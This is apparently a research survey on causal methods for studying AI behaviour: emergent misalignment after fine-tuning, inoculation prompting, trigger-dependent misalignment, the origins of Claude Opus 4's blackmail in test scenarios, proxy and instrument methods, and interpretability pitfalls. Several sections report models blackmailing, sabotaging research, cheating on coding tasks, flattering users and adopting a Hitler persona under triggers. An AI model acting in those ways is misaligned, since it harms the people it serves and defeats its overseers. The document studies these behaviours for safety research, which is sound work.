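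They also compared fine-tuned models with models that were only prompted to act evil. Across four models, the average correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.75 after fine-tuning on insecure code and −0.08 with the evil prompt. This is evidence against a uniform switch to an evil persona, but it doesn't rule out an inferred trait that appears mostly in contexts resembling the training data. Nadaf's fine-tuned model was uneven in this way. It gave no misaligned answers to some questions, while nearly half of its answers to others were misaligned.

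The direction associated with misalignment also varied between datasets. Removing a model's own misalignment direction reduced its misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%, but removing one taken from a model trained on insecure code raised them to 15.28%. These directions came from models after harmful fine-tuning, whereas Nadaf's came from the model before fine-tuning, so the studies tested different kinds of direction.

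Both accounts could be partly right, because distance predicts where misconduct will appear and an inferred trait is meant to explain why it appears at all. An experimenter could test them together by injecting Nadaf's subspace into a model that hasn't been fine-tuned and measuring whether the resulting misconduct declines with distance. If it doesn't, something else in fine-tuning must link the trait to the context.

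### Explaining the fault away

Inoculation prompting changes the evidence about the speaker without changing the answers the model trains on. Developers add an instruction that accounts for the fault during training, then leave it out when they use the model. The idea relies on a collider:

malicious speaker → insecure code ← instruction

Suppose that one speaker in ten is malicious, and that malicious speakers write insecure code 90% of the time, while other speakers do so 5% of the time. If a speaker writes insecure code without being told to, the probability that they are malicious is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.045), or 67%. If speakers are told to write insecure code and 80% of the non-malicious ones comply, the probability falls to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.72), or 11%. The code is then weaker evidence of malice because the instruction is another possible explanation for it.

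Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the method on GPT-4.1. In one simple test, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the finished model answered in English but still often used capitals. To reduce emergent misalignment, they added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts. This greatly reduced the wider misconduct caused by training on three datasets, including one of insecure code. The models still showed the narrow fault they were trained on, even without the instruction.

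That last finding helps us choose between graphs. If the narrow fault were enough to cause the wider misconduct, models that kept the fault should have kept the misconduct too. Inoculation separated the fault from the misconduct, which Nadaf's removal of the subspace could not do.

The instruction's meaning mattered. A description of code with subtle errors had a protective effect, but a similarly worded placebo that didn't mention errors had none. In another experiment, Tan and colleagues first taught a small model that a character called Bob spoke Spanish. "You are Bob" worked as an inoculation against Spanish only after this training. Similar training about a character called Alice, who used capitals, had a weaker effect.

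However, these results could arise even if the model infers nothing about the speaker's intent. Tan and colleagues suggest that an instruction makes the fault less surprising, so training changes the model less. If the model gives an answer probability p, the gradient of log p with respect to the answer's log-odds is 1 − p. An instruction that raises p from 0.05 to 0.80 therefore cuts this gradient from 0.95 to 0.20.

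*Inoculation Prompting* by Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), a separate paper with the same main title, supports the link with surprise in four of five cases. In those four, instructions that drew out a fault more strongly before training generally gave better protection, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90. In the fifth, none of the instructions made the untrained model cheat on coding problems, yet they still reduced the cheating it later learned. Small changes in wording could also matter. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" protected against flattery much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

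Part of the effect may have nothing to do with explanation. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites work by Riché and Warncke that attributes some of it to training with any fixed prompt. The model may learn to show the fault when that prompt is present. The failed placebo shows that a fixed prompt isn't always enough. But if this kind of learning contributes, the fault should return when the model is given a prompt like the one used in training.

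### Misalignment behind a trigger

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that the misalignment does return. It retested training on insecure code with an educational framing, the original example of explaining away. GPT-4.1 trained this way showed almost no misalignment on ordinary questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the questions included a similar educational framing. A model trained on secure code showed almost no misalignment with or without that framing. The effect varies between models, and GPT-4o barely showed it.

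The same pattern appeared after other attempted remedies. When only 20% of GPT-4o's training data was insecure code and the rest was harmless chat, misalignment stayed below 0.4% on ordinary questions. It rose to 22.3% when the prompt asked for the answer in a Python template like those in the insecure code. Someone who tested only ordinary questions would conclude that diluting the data had worked.

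The triggers can be hard to predict. In one test, a small set of training examples led GPT-4.1 to identify as Hitler in 31% of answers to a specially formatted question. Inoculation with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" almost eliminated this in most models. Restoring that sentence raised the rate to nearly 100%, and even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" could bring the persona back. Since that instruction has the opposite meaning, its similar wording must be part of what triggers the persona.

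*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers a possible link to the distance account. In two Qwen2.5 models, prompts that brought back a suppressed behaviour more strongly also produced activations closer to those of the inoculated training context. Similarity of activations predicted the behaviour better than similarity of wording did, but the evidence is only correlational.

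The problem is smaller in some forms of training. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction that asked for wrong answers. When they later repeated the instruction, misalignment was 21.6% if another model had written the training answers and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them. Including written reasoning in the training data also reduced the effect in a different model.

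These differences may help explain the 75% to 90% reduction in emergent misalignment that Anthropic reported when it used inoculation in reinforcement learning, where models learn from their own reasoning and answers. The evaluations didn't include the inoculation prompt used in training, so they don't measure how misaligned the models remained when given that prompt.

Leave-out retraining has the same limitation. If removing some data reduces the behaviour on ordinary prompts, the experimenter should also test prompts that resemble any related data still in the training set, because the removal may have changed only the conditions under which the behaviour appears.

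### The origin of Claude's blackmail

Changing the prompt showed when Claude Opus 4 would blackmail an executive, but not where in training that tendency came from. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, published in May 2026, considers two main hypotheses:

- Post-training, the later stage that shapes a model into an assistant, had accidentally rewarded such behaviour.
- The behaviour came from the pre-trained model, and post-training had failed to discourage it.

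Anthropic now believes the second is largely responsible. Its longer technical account, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), divides the first hypothesis into problems with training for good conduct and problems with the rest of post-training, such as training for capabilities.

In one experiment, a smaller Claude model went through a scaled-down version of post-training that focused on alignment data. The rate of misconduct fell slightly and then levelled off. This is good evidence that alignment training of that kind didn't create the problem. It is much weaker evidence about capability training, which could reward a ruthless pursuit of goals. The longer account also tracked models through reinforcement learning and found that their alignment improved, but those runs used environments aimed at harmlessness, so they can't rule out an effect from rewards that those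 environments didn't include.

Another experiment changed the AI's name in a scenario about sabotaging cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario wasn't called Claude. Kutasov and colleagues think the model falls back on expectations from pre-training when it moves away from the Claude character. The result suggests that safety training was partly tied to the name, but it doesn't show what the model falls back on or which texts it learned that from.

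In the experiments closest to the claim about stories, researchers trained models on new documents. Adding fictional stories about well-behaved AIs reduced misconduct, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. A larger set of such stories, together with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. So training on text about how AIs behave can change what a model does in settings very different from those in the text.

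But adding good stories is a different intervention from removing bad ones, and good stories could reduce blackmail whatever had caused it. The basic comparison also used a model that had received no extra documents. Giving that model an equal quantity of stories about ordinary or admirable people would have shown whether the portrayal of AI mattered. Kutasov and colleagues say they remain uncertain about what makes the stories work.

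The claim grew stronger as it spread. The technical account says that the model "most likely" learned its expectations of AIs from science fiction. In a post on X, quoted in Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, Anthropic named "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" as the original source of the behaviour. The post still worded this as a belief, and the text it described includes more than fiction. The headline of Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) narrowed the source to fiction, while The Next Web (2026) wrote that "Claude did what the stories said it would do."

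Anthropic's experiments moderately support the view that the blackmail originated in pre-training, but they give little direct evidence that stories about evil AI were the source. A model could also learn blackmail from the many accounts in pre-training text of people who use secrets to protect themselves. To test this directly, researchers could pre-train one model without text about evil AIs and another without an equal amount of other fiction, give both the same post-training, and compare their blackmail rates.

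A cheaper version would train some copies of a base model on stories about AIs that blackmail, and other copies on an equal length of stories about people who do. That could show whether the AI stories can raise the rate of blackmail, but not that they did so in Claude Opus 4.

The headline also gives only one of the two causes in Anthropic's account. The pre-trained tendency led to blackmail because safety training hadn't removed it, and at the time that training was mostly ordinary chat without software tools. When the researchers added tool definitions and more varied system prompts to some of the chat environments, misconduct fell faster during training, even though the tasks never required the tools. "Claude's safety training didn't cover work as an agent" is therefore as fair a summary as the headline about science fiction, and Anthropic tested that explanation more directly.

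## What can be done when the hidden driver is not measured

Editing an answer, steering a model and retraining it all require access to the system. Sometimes an investigator has only records, because the company has withdrawn the model, retraining costs too much, or the scores came from people who can't grade the same answer again without being influenced by the first time. The records may also omit the hidden driver. For example, *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) points out that in preference data, a user's expertise may influence both which answers they compare and which one they prefer.

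### What a correlation with the driver implies

Suppose the behaviour B and the signal R each have a correlation of 0.7 with the hidden driver H. It is tempting to conclude that B and R must go together. But if the two correlations with H are r₁ and r₂, the correlation between B and R can lie anywhere in the range:

r₁r₂ ± √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²))

Here that is 0.49 ± 0.51, or from −0.02 to 1. *Measures of Correlation for Multiple Variables* (2014) treats variables as directions and correlations as the cosines of the angles between them. A correlation of 0.7 is an angle of about 46°, so B and R may point the same way, which gives a correlation of 1, or lie on opposite sides of H, about 91° apart, which gives −0.02. B and R are guaranteed to correlate positively only if r₁² + r₂² is more than 1.

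In a pure linear fork, the correlation between the two effects equals r₁r₂, which is 0.49. The running example is also a linear fork, because a straight line always fits when H has only two values. Thoroughness has a correlation of 0.8 with length and 0.6 with the score, so the correlation between length and score is 0.48. If the observed correlation is clearly different from r₁r₂, something other than a linear fork through H is affecting it.

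Without linearity, even the sign can change. Let H be low, medium or high equally often, and let it determine the other two variables completely:

| H | B | R |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 0 |
| Medium | 0 | 3 |
| High | 3 | 2 |

B and R each have a correlation of about 0.65 with H, but their correlation with each other is −0.14. *Qualitative Evaluation of Associations by the Transitivity of the Association Signs* (2014) gives other examples in which two variables are each positively associated with a common cause but not with each other.

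### Surrogate endpoints

Doctors have long dealt with proxies that predict an outcome well but fail as targets. A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that a trial uses in place of the outcome that matters, usually because it is quicker to observe. After a heart attack, patients with frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppress the extra beats.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this practice on patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress. Journal Watch reports that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* reports that the risk of death from arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, was 3.6 times as high. The review also warns against extending the result to heart conditions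 the trial didn't study.

CAST shows that suppressing the extra beats with these drugs was a bad target, but not that the beats are harmless. Damaged heart muscle may cause both the beats and the deaths, which would be a fork. Or the beats may be dangerous, and the drugs may do more harm by another route than they prevent by suppressing the beats.

In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed that a surrogate should screen off the treatment from the outcome, meaning that once we know the surrogate, also knowing the treatment doesn't help us predict the outcome. The extra heartbeats failed this test. If they had passed, and more extra beats meant more deaths, suppressing them with the drugs would have saved lives.

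Passing the test is weaker evidence than it seems. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* cites the objection that the criterion ignores common causes of the surrogate and the outcome. With such a cause U, the surrogate is a collider:

treatment → surrogate ← U → outcome

Conditioning on the surrogate then links the treatment to U, which can hide a direct harm or create the appearance of one. *Criteria for surrogate end points* gave the name "surrogate paradox" to cases where a treatment improves the surrogate and the surrogate improves the outcome, but the treatment makes the outcome worse. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) constructs a case where Prentice's criterion holds exactly but a version of the paradox still occurs for individuals.

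*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* lists three questions from the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele for spotting a misleading surrogate. They also apply to a developer who changes a model and uses an automatic evaluation as a surrogate for user satisfaction:

- Might the change harm users by a route that bypasses the evaluation, such as slower answers?
- Might evaluation scores and satisfaction go together only because of a common cause?
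- Might the change raise scores on some tasks, while scores matter to users only on others?

Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, studies this decision for products built on language models. The developer needs trial-level surrogacy, which means that across many past changes, the effect on the evaluation predicts the effect on users. Schultzberg proves that either trial-level surrogacy or Prentice's criterion can hold without the other. Agreement between an automatic judge and human graders on single answers doesn't establish trial-level surrogacy.

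The judge's errors can even reverse the sign of an effect. Suppose a change to a model lowers its share of good answers from 60% to 58%, and the judge passes 90% of good answers and 10% of bad ones. The pass rate then falls by 1.6 points, which understates the harm but has the right sign. But if the change also makes bad answers more polished, so that the judge passes 20% of them, the pass rate rises from 58.0% to 60.6%. Testing on more questions would make the estimate more precise but would not correct its sign.

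Noise in past measurements causes the opposite problem by hiding a good surrogate. In Schultzberg's illustration, evaluation effects explain 60% of the variation in true user effects but only 24% of the variation in measured ones. Analysts can correct for this using the known sizes of the measurement errors. But even with precise measurements, the relationship was weak across 183 changes from an archive of headline experiments by the website Upworthy, and Schultzberg's decision rule required a live test for every change.

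When teams follow a rule that lets them release some changes without a live test, they stop collecting the data that could show the rule has gone wrong. Schultzberg therefore recommends testing a random share of those changes anyway.

### Adjusting for an imperfect measurement

If someone has measured the hidden driver roughly, adjusting for that measurement may seem good enough. Take the fork from the running example, where half of all answers are thorough, 90% of thorough answers and 10% of others are long, and 80% of thorough answers and 20% of others score high. Now add a rating W that correctly identifies whether an answer is thorough 80% of the time. These are the shares of answers with high scores:

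| | W = 1 (rated thorough) | W = 0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 78.4% | 61.5% | 70.0% |
| Short | 38.5% | 21.6% | 30.0% |

The raw difference between long and short answers is 0.48. Adjusting for the thoroughness rating W reduces it only to 0.40, although the true effect of length is zero. Among answers rated thorough, 97% of the long ones really are thorough, compared with 31% of the short ones, so the comparison still mixes length with thoroughness. A larger sample doesn't remove this bias. For the same reason, a reward model with a noisy measure of content gave length a false weight.

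If we know how often W is wrong, we can remove the bias. In a set of 1,000 answers, 370 are long with a high score. Of these, W rates 290 as thorough and 80 as not. Let t be the true number of thorough answers among the 370, and s the number of others:

0.8t + 0.2s = 290
0.2t + 0.8s = 80

The solution is t = 360 and s = 10. The same step for the 130 long answers with low scores gives 90 thorough ones and 40 others. So among long answers, 80% of the thorough ones (360 of 450) score high, compared with 20% of the others (10 of 50). The rates are the same for short answers, so the estimated effect of length is zero.

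Solving these equations amounts to inverting the matrix of W's error rates. Pearl (2012), in *On Measurement Bias in Causal Inference*, sets out the general method, adapted from work by Sander Greenland and Timothy Lash. Pearl warns that the estimate becomes more variable, and that it is biased if the assumed error rates are wrong. In this example, small mistakes matter a great deal:

| Assumed accuracy of W | Estimated effect of length |
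|---|---|
| 100% (plain adjustment) | 0.40 |
| 90% | 0.33 |
| 85% | 0.24 |
| 80% (correct) | 0 |
| 79% | −0.11 |
| 75% | None, because s would be −25 |

A negative count shows that the assumed accuracy conflicts with the data. Here that rules out accuracies below about 78%, but every higher value gives a possible answer. An investigator can estimate the accuracy by having experts carefully label a random sample.

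The simple version also assumes that W's errors depend only on thoroughness. That assumption is likely to fail if W comes from a language model, because length may affect how the model rates thoroughness. The investigator then needs separate error rates for long and short answers, and for high and low scores if the error rates differ between those too.

### Two proxies instead of known error rates

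Manabu Kuroki and Pearl showed that with a second, independent proxy of H, one can sometimes work out the error rates from the data. In *Identifying Causal Effects With Proxy Variables of an Unmeasured Confounder*, Miao, Geng and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2016) then proved that the causal effect can be identified even when the error rates can't be.

Their result is the basis of proximal causal inference. Tchetgen Tchetgen, Ying and colleagues (2020), in *An Introduction to Proximal Causal Learning*, describe the roles of the two proxies:

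- The treatment-side proxy may affect the supposed cause, B. It must have no link to R except through B and H.
- The outcome-side proxy may affect R. It must have no link to B or to the other proxy except through H.

Their example is a study of HIV treatment. Doctors use a patient's CD4 cell count to decide when to start treatment, but the count is only a noisy measure of the state of the immune system, so it can serve on the treatment side. If the outcome is cognitive decline, a mental function test score can serve on the outcome side.

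For answer length, the rating W could be the treatment-side proxy, provided that the rater works after the scoring and the grader never sees the rating. It may even be swayed by length. Let the outcome-side proxy V record whether the model consulted several sources before it began to write, and suppose that V matches thoroughness 70% of the time. The four groups then look like this:

| | V = 1 | High scores |
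|---|---|---|
| Long, W = 1 | 68.9% | 78.4% |
| Long, W = 0 | 57.7% | 61.5% |
| Short, W = 1 | 42.3% | 38.5% |
| Short, W = 0 | 31.1% | 21.6% |

Among long answers, the share with V = 1 is 11.2 points higher when W = 1 than when W = 0, and the share with high scores is 16.8 points higher, a ratio of 1.5. Across all answers, 50% have V = 1. Among long answers with W = 0, 57.7% do, so these answers are more thorough than average. Their share of high scores is 61.5%, and subtracting 1.5 × 7.7 points to correct for the extra thoroughness gives 50%. The same correction for short answers also gives 50%, so the effect of length is zero. The calculation did not use the error rates of W or V.

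All four groups also lie on one straight line, as they should if length has no effect. Miao and colleagues use this idea to test statistically whether there is any effect, which can work in some cases where the proxies are too coarse to estimate its size.

The method also needs completeness, meaning that the proxies must vary with every aspect of H that matters. If all the variables are categorical, each proxy needs at least as many categories as H. A yes/no rating therefore can't stand in for three levels of thoroughness, or for thoroughness and confidence together. The data can show that two proxies are related, but can't rule out further levels of H. According to *Semiparametric proximal causal inference* (2020), a distribution that fails completeness can be arbitrarily close to one that satisfies it. When completeness fails, *Partial Identification of Causal Effects Using Proxy Variables*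 (2023) gives a range for the effect instead of a single value.

The separation of the proxies is the assumption most likely to fail in an AI study. Consulting more sources may directly lengthen an answer, and two ratings from language models may contain the same mistakes. The estimates are also unstable when the proxies are weak, because the calculation then divides by a small difference.

Applications to language models are hard to find, as recent work mostly develops general methods. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (2025) uses a system's successive observations as proxies for its hidden state. *Proximal Balancing for Causal Effect Estimation under Unmeasured Confounding* (Jung, 2026) presents a way to learn a summary of the proxies that makes the groups comparable, without assigning each proxy a role.

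### Negative controls

Earlier work used the term "negative controls" for these two kinds of proxy. Researchers also use negative controls in a simpler way, to check for an effect where there shouldn't be one.

Suppose a behaviour becomes more common after a developer introduces a new reward. A negative control outcome is a behaviour that the reward could not have affected. If that behaviour also became more common, some other change, such as new pre-training data, may explain both increases. A negative control exposure is something that shares the reward's confounders but can't affect the behaviour, such as a score that the developer logs but never uses in training. If the behaviour correlates as strongly with the unused score as with the real reward, its correlation with the reward is poor evidence that the reward caused the behaviour.

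The most likely failure is that the reward affected the control behaviour. All of a model's behaviours depend on the same weights, and emergent misalignment shows that narrow training can have broad effects. Also, if the control behaviour does not change, that is evidence only against confounders that would have changed it.

Some experiments on language models use placebos that work like negative control exposures. When Zhou and colleagues trained models to report what had influenced their answers, they trained a comparison model on reports taken from other examples chosen at random. This kept the format of the training data but removed the correct labels, so any gain both models showed could not have come from those labels.

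*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) shows how a placebo can retain part of what it is meant to remove. The study examines why small agents repeat a tool call that they have just watched fail. The placebo, a transcript in which a different call had failed, removed 13.7 nats (units of log-probability), which was most of the effect. But the substitute call shared most of its text with the original, so some copying could still occur. The 13.7 nats are therefore a lower bound on the part of the effect that comes from the exact call.

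### Instruments

An instrument is a variable that influences the supposed cause and affects the outcome only through it. It must also share no hidden cause with the outcome. If an instrument Z takes two values and the effect is the same for every answer, the effect of B on R is:

(change in R when Z changes) / (change in B when Z changes)

A randomized prompt can fail as an instrument for the effect of length on human approval. If a coin flip decides whether the model is asked for a long answer, nothing else can have caused the request. But the request must also affect approval only through length, and the model may take it as a request for detail too. Suppose the request raises the share of long answers from 40% to 80% and the share of thorough ones from 50% to 60%. In the fork, the share of high scores then rises from 50% to 56%, and the formula gives an effect of 6 / 40 = 0.15, although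 the true effect of length is zero.

*Compared to What?* (2026) argues that this problem affects every edit to a prompt, because an experimenter can change a variable only by changing words, and the words have effects of their own. The problem is worse with a random seed, which is random by construction and does change the length of an answer, but also changes everything else about the answer.

Fokoué proposes instruments as the remedy for reward models that favour surface features. Editing the answers is a more direct way to study the reward model's own score, so instruments are more useful for judgments that no one can rerun. The condition also matters less if the question is about the prompt itself. *Optimizing Prompts for Large Language Models* (2026) varies the prompt while holding the user's query fixed, so it can compare whole prompts without assuming which feature matters.

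Where some randomization is possible, randomizing the cause of interest may be better. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026) deals with records in which the choice of language model is confounded, and uses a set of randomized comparisons as its unbiased baseline.

### The front-door formula

The front-door method uses a mediator M instead of a measurement of H. It applies if B affects R only through M, if nothing confounds B and M, and if the only confounding between M and R runs through B. The formula is:

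P(R | do(B=b)) = Σₘ P(m | b) Σ_b′ P(R | m, b′) P(b′)

The first part gives the effect of B on M, and the second gives the effect of M on R with B held fixed. Suppose human graders use a website that hides some of the text behind a "show more" button in 90% of long answers and 10% of short ones. Apart from length, only the size of the grader's screen affects whether text is hidden, and screen size has no other link to the score. If hiding text lowers the share of high scores by 20 points among both long and short answers, the effect of length on that share is (0.9 − 0.1) × (−0.20) = −0.16, however strongly thoroughness affects both length and score.

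The condition most likely to fail is that the whole effect passes through the mediator. For example, long answers may also tire the graders, and the formula would not include that effect.

Some papers have applied this method to language models. *Debiasing Large Language Models via Adaptive Causal Prompting with Sketch-of-Thought* (2026) treats written reasoning as the mediator between a prompt and an answer, with the model's internal biases as the hidden confounder. *Unbiased Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks in Large Language Models* (2025) does the same, but also adjusts for other observed variables that interact with the reasoning, because the standard conditions fail when there are such interactions.

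Even then, the prompt's whole effect has to pass through the text. It didn't on GPT-4's addition problems, so the front-door formula would have given a wrong estimate there. The method would also fail if an internal state shaped both the reasoning and the answer, because that state would confound the mediator and the outcome.

### Sensitivity analysis

When none of these methods applies, an investigator can still ask how strong a hidden driver would have to be to explain the whole correlation. The E-value, introduced by VanderWeele and Peng Ding in 2017, answers this for risk ratios. *Climate-resilient electric vehicle charging infrastructure for sustainable cities* (2026), which uses it in a study of maintenance, gives the formula:

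E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

In the running example, long answers score high 74% of the time and short ones 26%, a risk ratio of 2.85, which gives an E-value of about 5.1. A hidden driver could explain the correlation if it were linked to both length and score by risk ratios of at least 5.1.

The true effect in the fork is zero, despite the reassuring E-value. The E-value assumes the two links are equally strong, but a stronger link on one side can offset a weaker one on the other. If the links have risk ratios a and c, the largest risk ratio they can produce on their own is ac / (a + c − 1). Thoroughness is nine times as common among long answers as among short ones, and it makes a high score four times as likely, so it can produce a ratio of up to 36 / 12 = 3, enough to explain the observed 2.85.

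A number like 5.1 therefore means little until someone judges how strong the plausible hidden drivers are. A risk ratio of 5 is large in epidemiology but may be ordinary in an AI study, because the same prompt and weights influence everything a model writes. Here, too, recent work uses language models more as assistants than as subjects. Xiang (2026), in *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference*, had them calculate E-values for four published studies and suggest unmeasured confounders, and found the suggestions plausible. *IV Co-Scientist* (2026) similarly prompts language models to propose instruments. An investigator can use such lists to decide what to measure next, but still needs to estimate how strong a plausible confounder is before counting it for or against a causal claim.

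## Where causal graphs fail for learned systems

An investigator who has only records may have to guess how strong a hidden cause is, but one who has the model's weights can fix the prompt and random seed, record every number the model computes and change any of them. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Hydra Effect* that neural networks reverse the usual difficulty of causal research. Researchers know a network's causal graph completely, down to single parameters, but the parameters have no obvious meaning.

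Outsiders rarely know which data and rewards produced a model's weights, which is a serious gap for questions about learning. But this hidden training history can't confound a comparison between runs of one finished model, because it is the same in every run, and a factor that never varies can't produce a correlation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this point about atoms, which are always present. Training history can still confound comparisons between models, which usually differ in many ways at once.

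Coarse labels for internal states can also create misleading correlations. Suppose an internal state is low, medium or high equally often, and a model admits its mistakes 10%, 50% and 90% of the time at these levels. It declines to flatter users at the same rates, and the two behaviours are independent at each level. A researcher labels the medium and high levels "honest". Each behaviour occurs in 70% of the honest runs, so if they were independent, both would occur in 49%. Both actually occur in 53%, the average of 25% and 81%. This correlation comes from combining two levels under one label, but it could be mistaken for a second hidden cause. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a coarsened version of a common cause generally doesn't screen off its effects from each other.

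Finally, a closed interface hides nearly all of a system's workings from researchers. The provider may add instructions, filter answers or switch models between two requests, and any of these could change several behaviours at once.

### One set of activations, several graphs

Suppose a layer contains two numbers, danger (D) and urgency (U), and the model's tendency to refuse equals D. Three researchers describe this layer with different pairs of variables:

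| Variables | Formula for refusal | Effect of raising U by 1 with the other variable fixed |
|---|---|---|
| D and U | D | 0 |
| E = D − U, and U | E + U | +1 |
| S = D + U, and U | S − U | −1 |

All three are right, and each pair contains the same information. But "change only the urgency" means a different edit in each row, because raising U while holding E or S fixed also changes D. In published work, this problem can appear as two groups editing the same concept and finding opposite effects, or as a steering direction that also alters a second concept.

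More varied data can help separate concepts that often change together. Joshi and colleagues describe a method that learns concepts from pairs of texts that differ in some way. It can recover sentiment if sentiment sometimes changes alone, but if sentiment and topic always change together, it finds only the combination. An experimenter therefore needs examples in which one concept changes without the other, and should report what each edit held fixed.

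### Effects that cancel

The faithfulness condition rules out effects that cancel exactly. Suppose a deadline makes a coding agent 30 percentage points more likely to skip its tests, but also makes it plan more carefully, which lowers the rate by 30 points. The total effect is 0.3 − 0.3 = 0, so neither the records nor a randomised experiment on the deadline would show an effect, and an algorithm that infers graphs from data would leave the deadline out. Only an experiment that held the planning fixed would reveal the direct effect.

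Training can build cancellation into a network, so exact cancellation may not be the coincidence that people usually assume when they defend faithfulness. Near-cancellation causes much the same trouble. If the direct effect were 0.30 and the indirect effect −0.28, the total would be 0.02, and detecting a difference that small between rates near 50% takes about 10,000 runs per condition.

McGrath and colleagues found something like this in a 7-billion-parameter language model. They gave it 1,209 prompts that called for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to the score of the model's top answer when nothing else changes. The total effect is how far that score falls when they replace the layer's output with its output on another prompt and let the later layers respond. For most prompts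 and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although they had expected it to be at least as large.

Part of the reason was that when they knocked out one attention layer, a later one often took over. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Some late non-attention layers, which normally lower the top answer's score, also lowered it less. For layers in the middle of the network, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score.

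A toy model shows how a backup can hide a real cause. Let the output be y = x + f, where x is the main component and normally equals the input u. The backup f is 0 while x = u and becomes u when x is removed. Removing x therefore leaves y unchanged, although x supplied the whole signal in the intact network.

The Hydra effect appears after damage, but layers also counteract one another in ordinary runs. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven families of open models, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring contributions was about −0.2, so if the two are equally long, the second removes about a fifth of the first. When the researchers changed how much one layer contributed, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion. The pattern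 was missing early in pre-training and grew stronger later, so the models learned it.

An experimenter can look for backups by comparing a component's direct effect with its total effect. A large direct effect with a small total effect suggests that another component compensated, and removing the component together with its suspected backup would test this. Compensation is usually incomplete, so removing one component alone still provides some information.

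### Activations the model never produces

A successful edit can mislead too, if it puts the network in a state that no ordinary prompt would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show how easily this happens in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a model's natural activations all lie within a circle of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge, but patching the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the circle. Grant, Han and colleagues found similar departures in language models with three common methods, including distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses training to find the directions in a model's activations that correspond to a chosen variable.

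Leaving the natural range is harmless if later layers ignore the difference. Grant and colleagues call it pernicious if it activates a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) illustrates such a pathway with a network of three hidden units. These equations have the structure it describes:

- h₁ = x
- h₂ = 0
- h₃ = x
- output = 2h₂ + h₃

The network's output is 2h₂ + h₃, where h₃ copies the input and h₂ is zero for every input. A third unit, h₁, has no effect on the output. Patching h₃ from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1 changes the output from 1 to 5, as it should. Patching along the direction that weights h₁ and h₂ equally gives the same result. The two runs differ by 4 in h₁, and the patch spreads this difference evenly, adding 2 to each unit. This raises h₂ to 2, so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, even though h₂ carries no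 information about the input in an unpatched run.

Replacing both h₁ and h₂ in full exposes the illusion, because h₂ is zero in both runs and the output stays at 1. The same comparison is useful in real models. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites a case in which patching one direction within a layer cut the difference between two answers' scores by 46.7%, while patching the entire layer gave −8% on the same measure. Such a mismatch suggests an illusion but doesn't prove one, since a direction that the original researchers had validated also had a larger effect than patching everything. Another check is to patch only the part of the direction that later layers use. In the toy network that part is h₂, and patching it alone doesn't change the output.

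It is harder to establish how often an edit succeeds through a pathway the model doesn't normally use, because nobody knows in advance which successes are genuine. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested this by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were silent on every test prompt, so switching them off showed which edits depended on them. In one task, the model had to choose "he" or "she", and distributed alignment search (DAS) was trained with a planted pathway present. When that pathway made individual units unusually active, 81% to 100% of DAS's successes came mostly through it. Optimisation evidently finds such shortcuts where they exist. Random-direction controls test whether a steering effect is specific, but not whether the model ever uses the same route without steering.

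Measuring how far an edit moves the activations from natural ones did worse than guessing on this task, with AUROCs of 0.21 to 0.46 for two common distance measures. Liu and Chen's check instead limits later units to the values they take in ordinary runs and measures how much of the decision disappears. Its AUROC was 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway made individual units unusually active, but fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models when every unit stayed within its normal range and only the combination was unnatural.

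In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits relied on unusual activity in single units. This suggests that ordinary edits to these models seldom succeed for the wrong reason, though the check would miss pathways whose activity stays within the normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of successful edits on one grammar task relied on such unusual activity, but only when the researchers stopped DAS from using the genuine directions.

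### Several explanations that pass the same test

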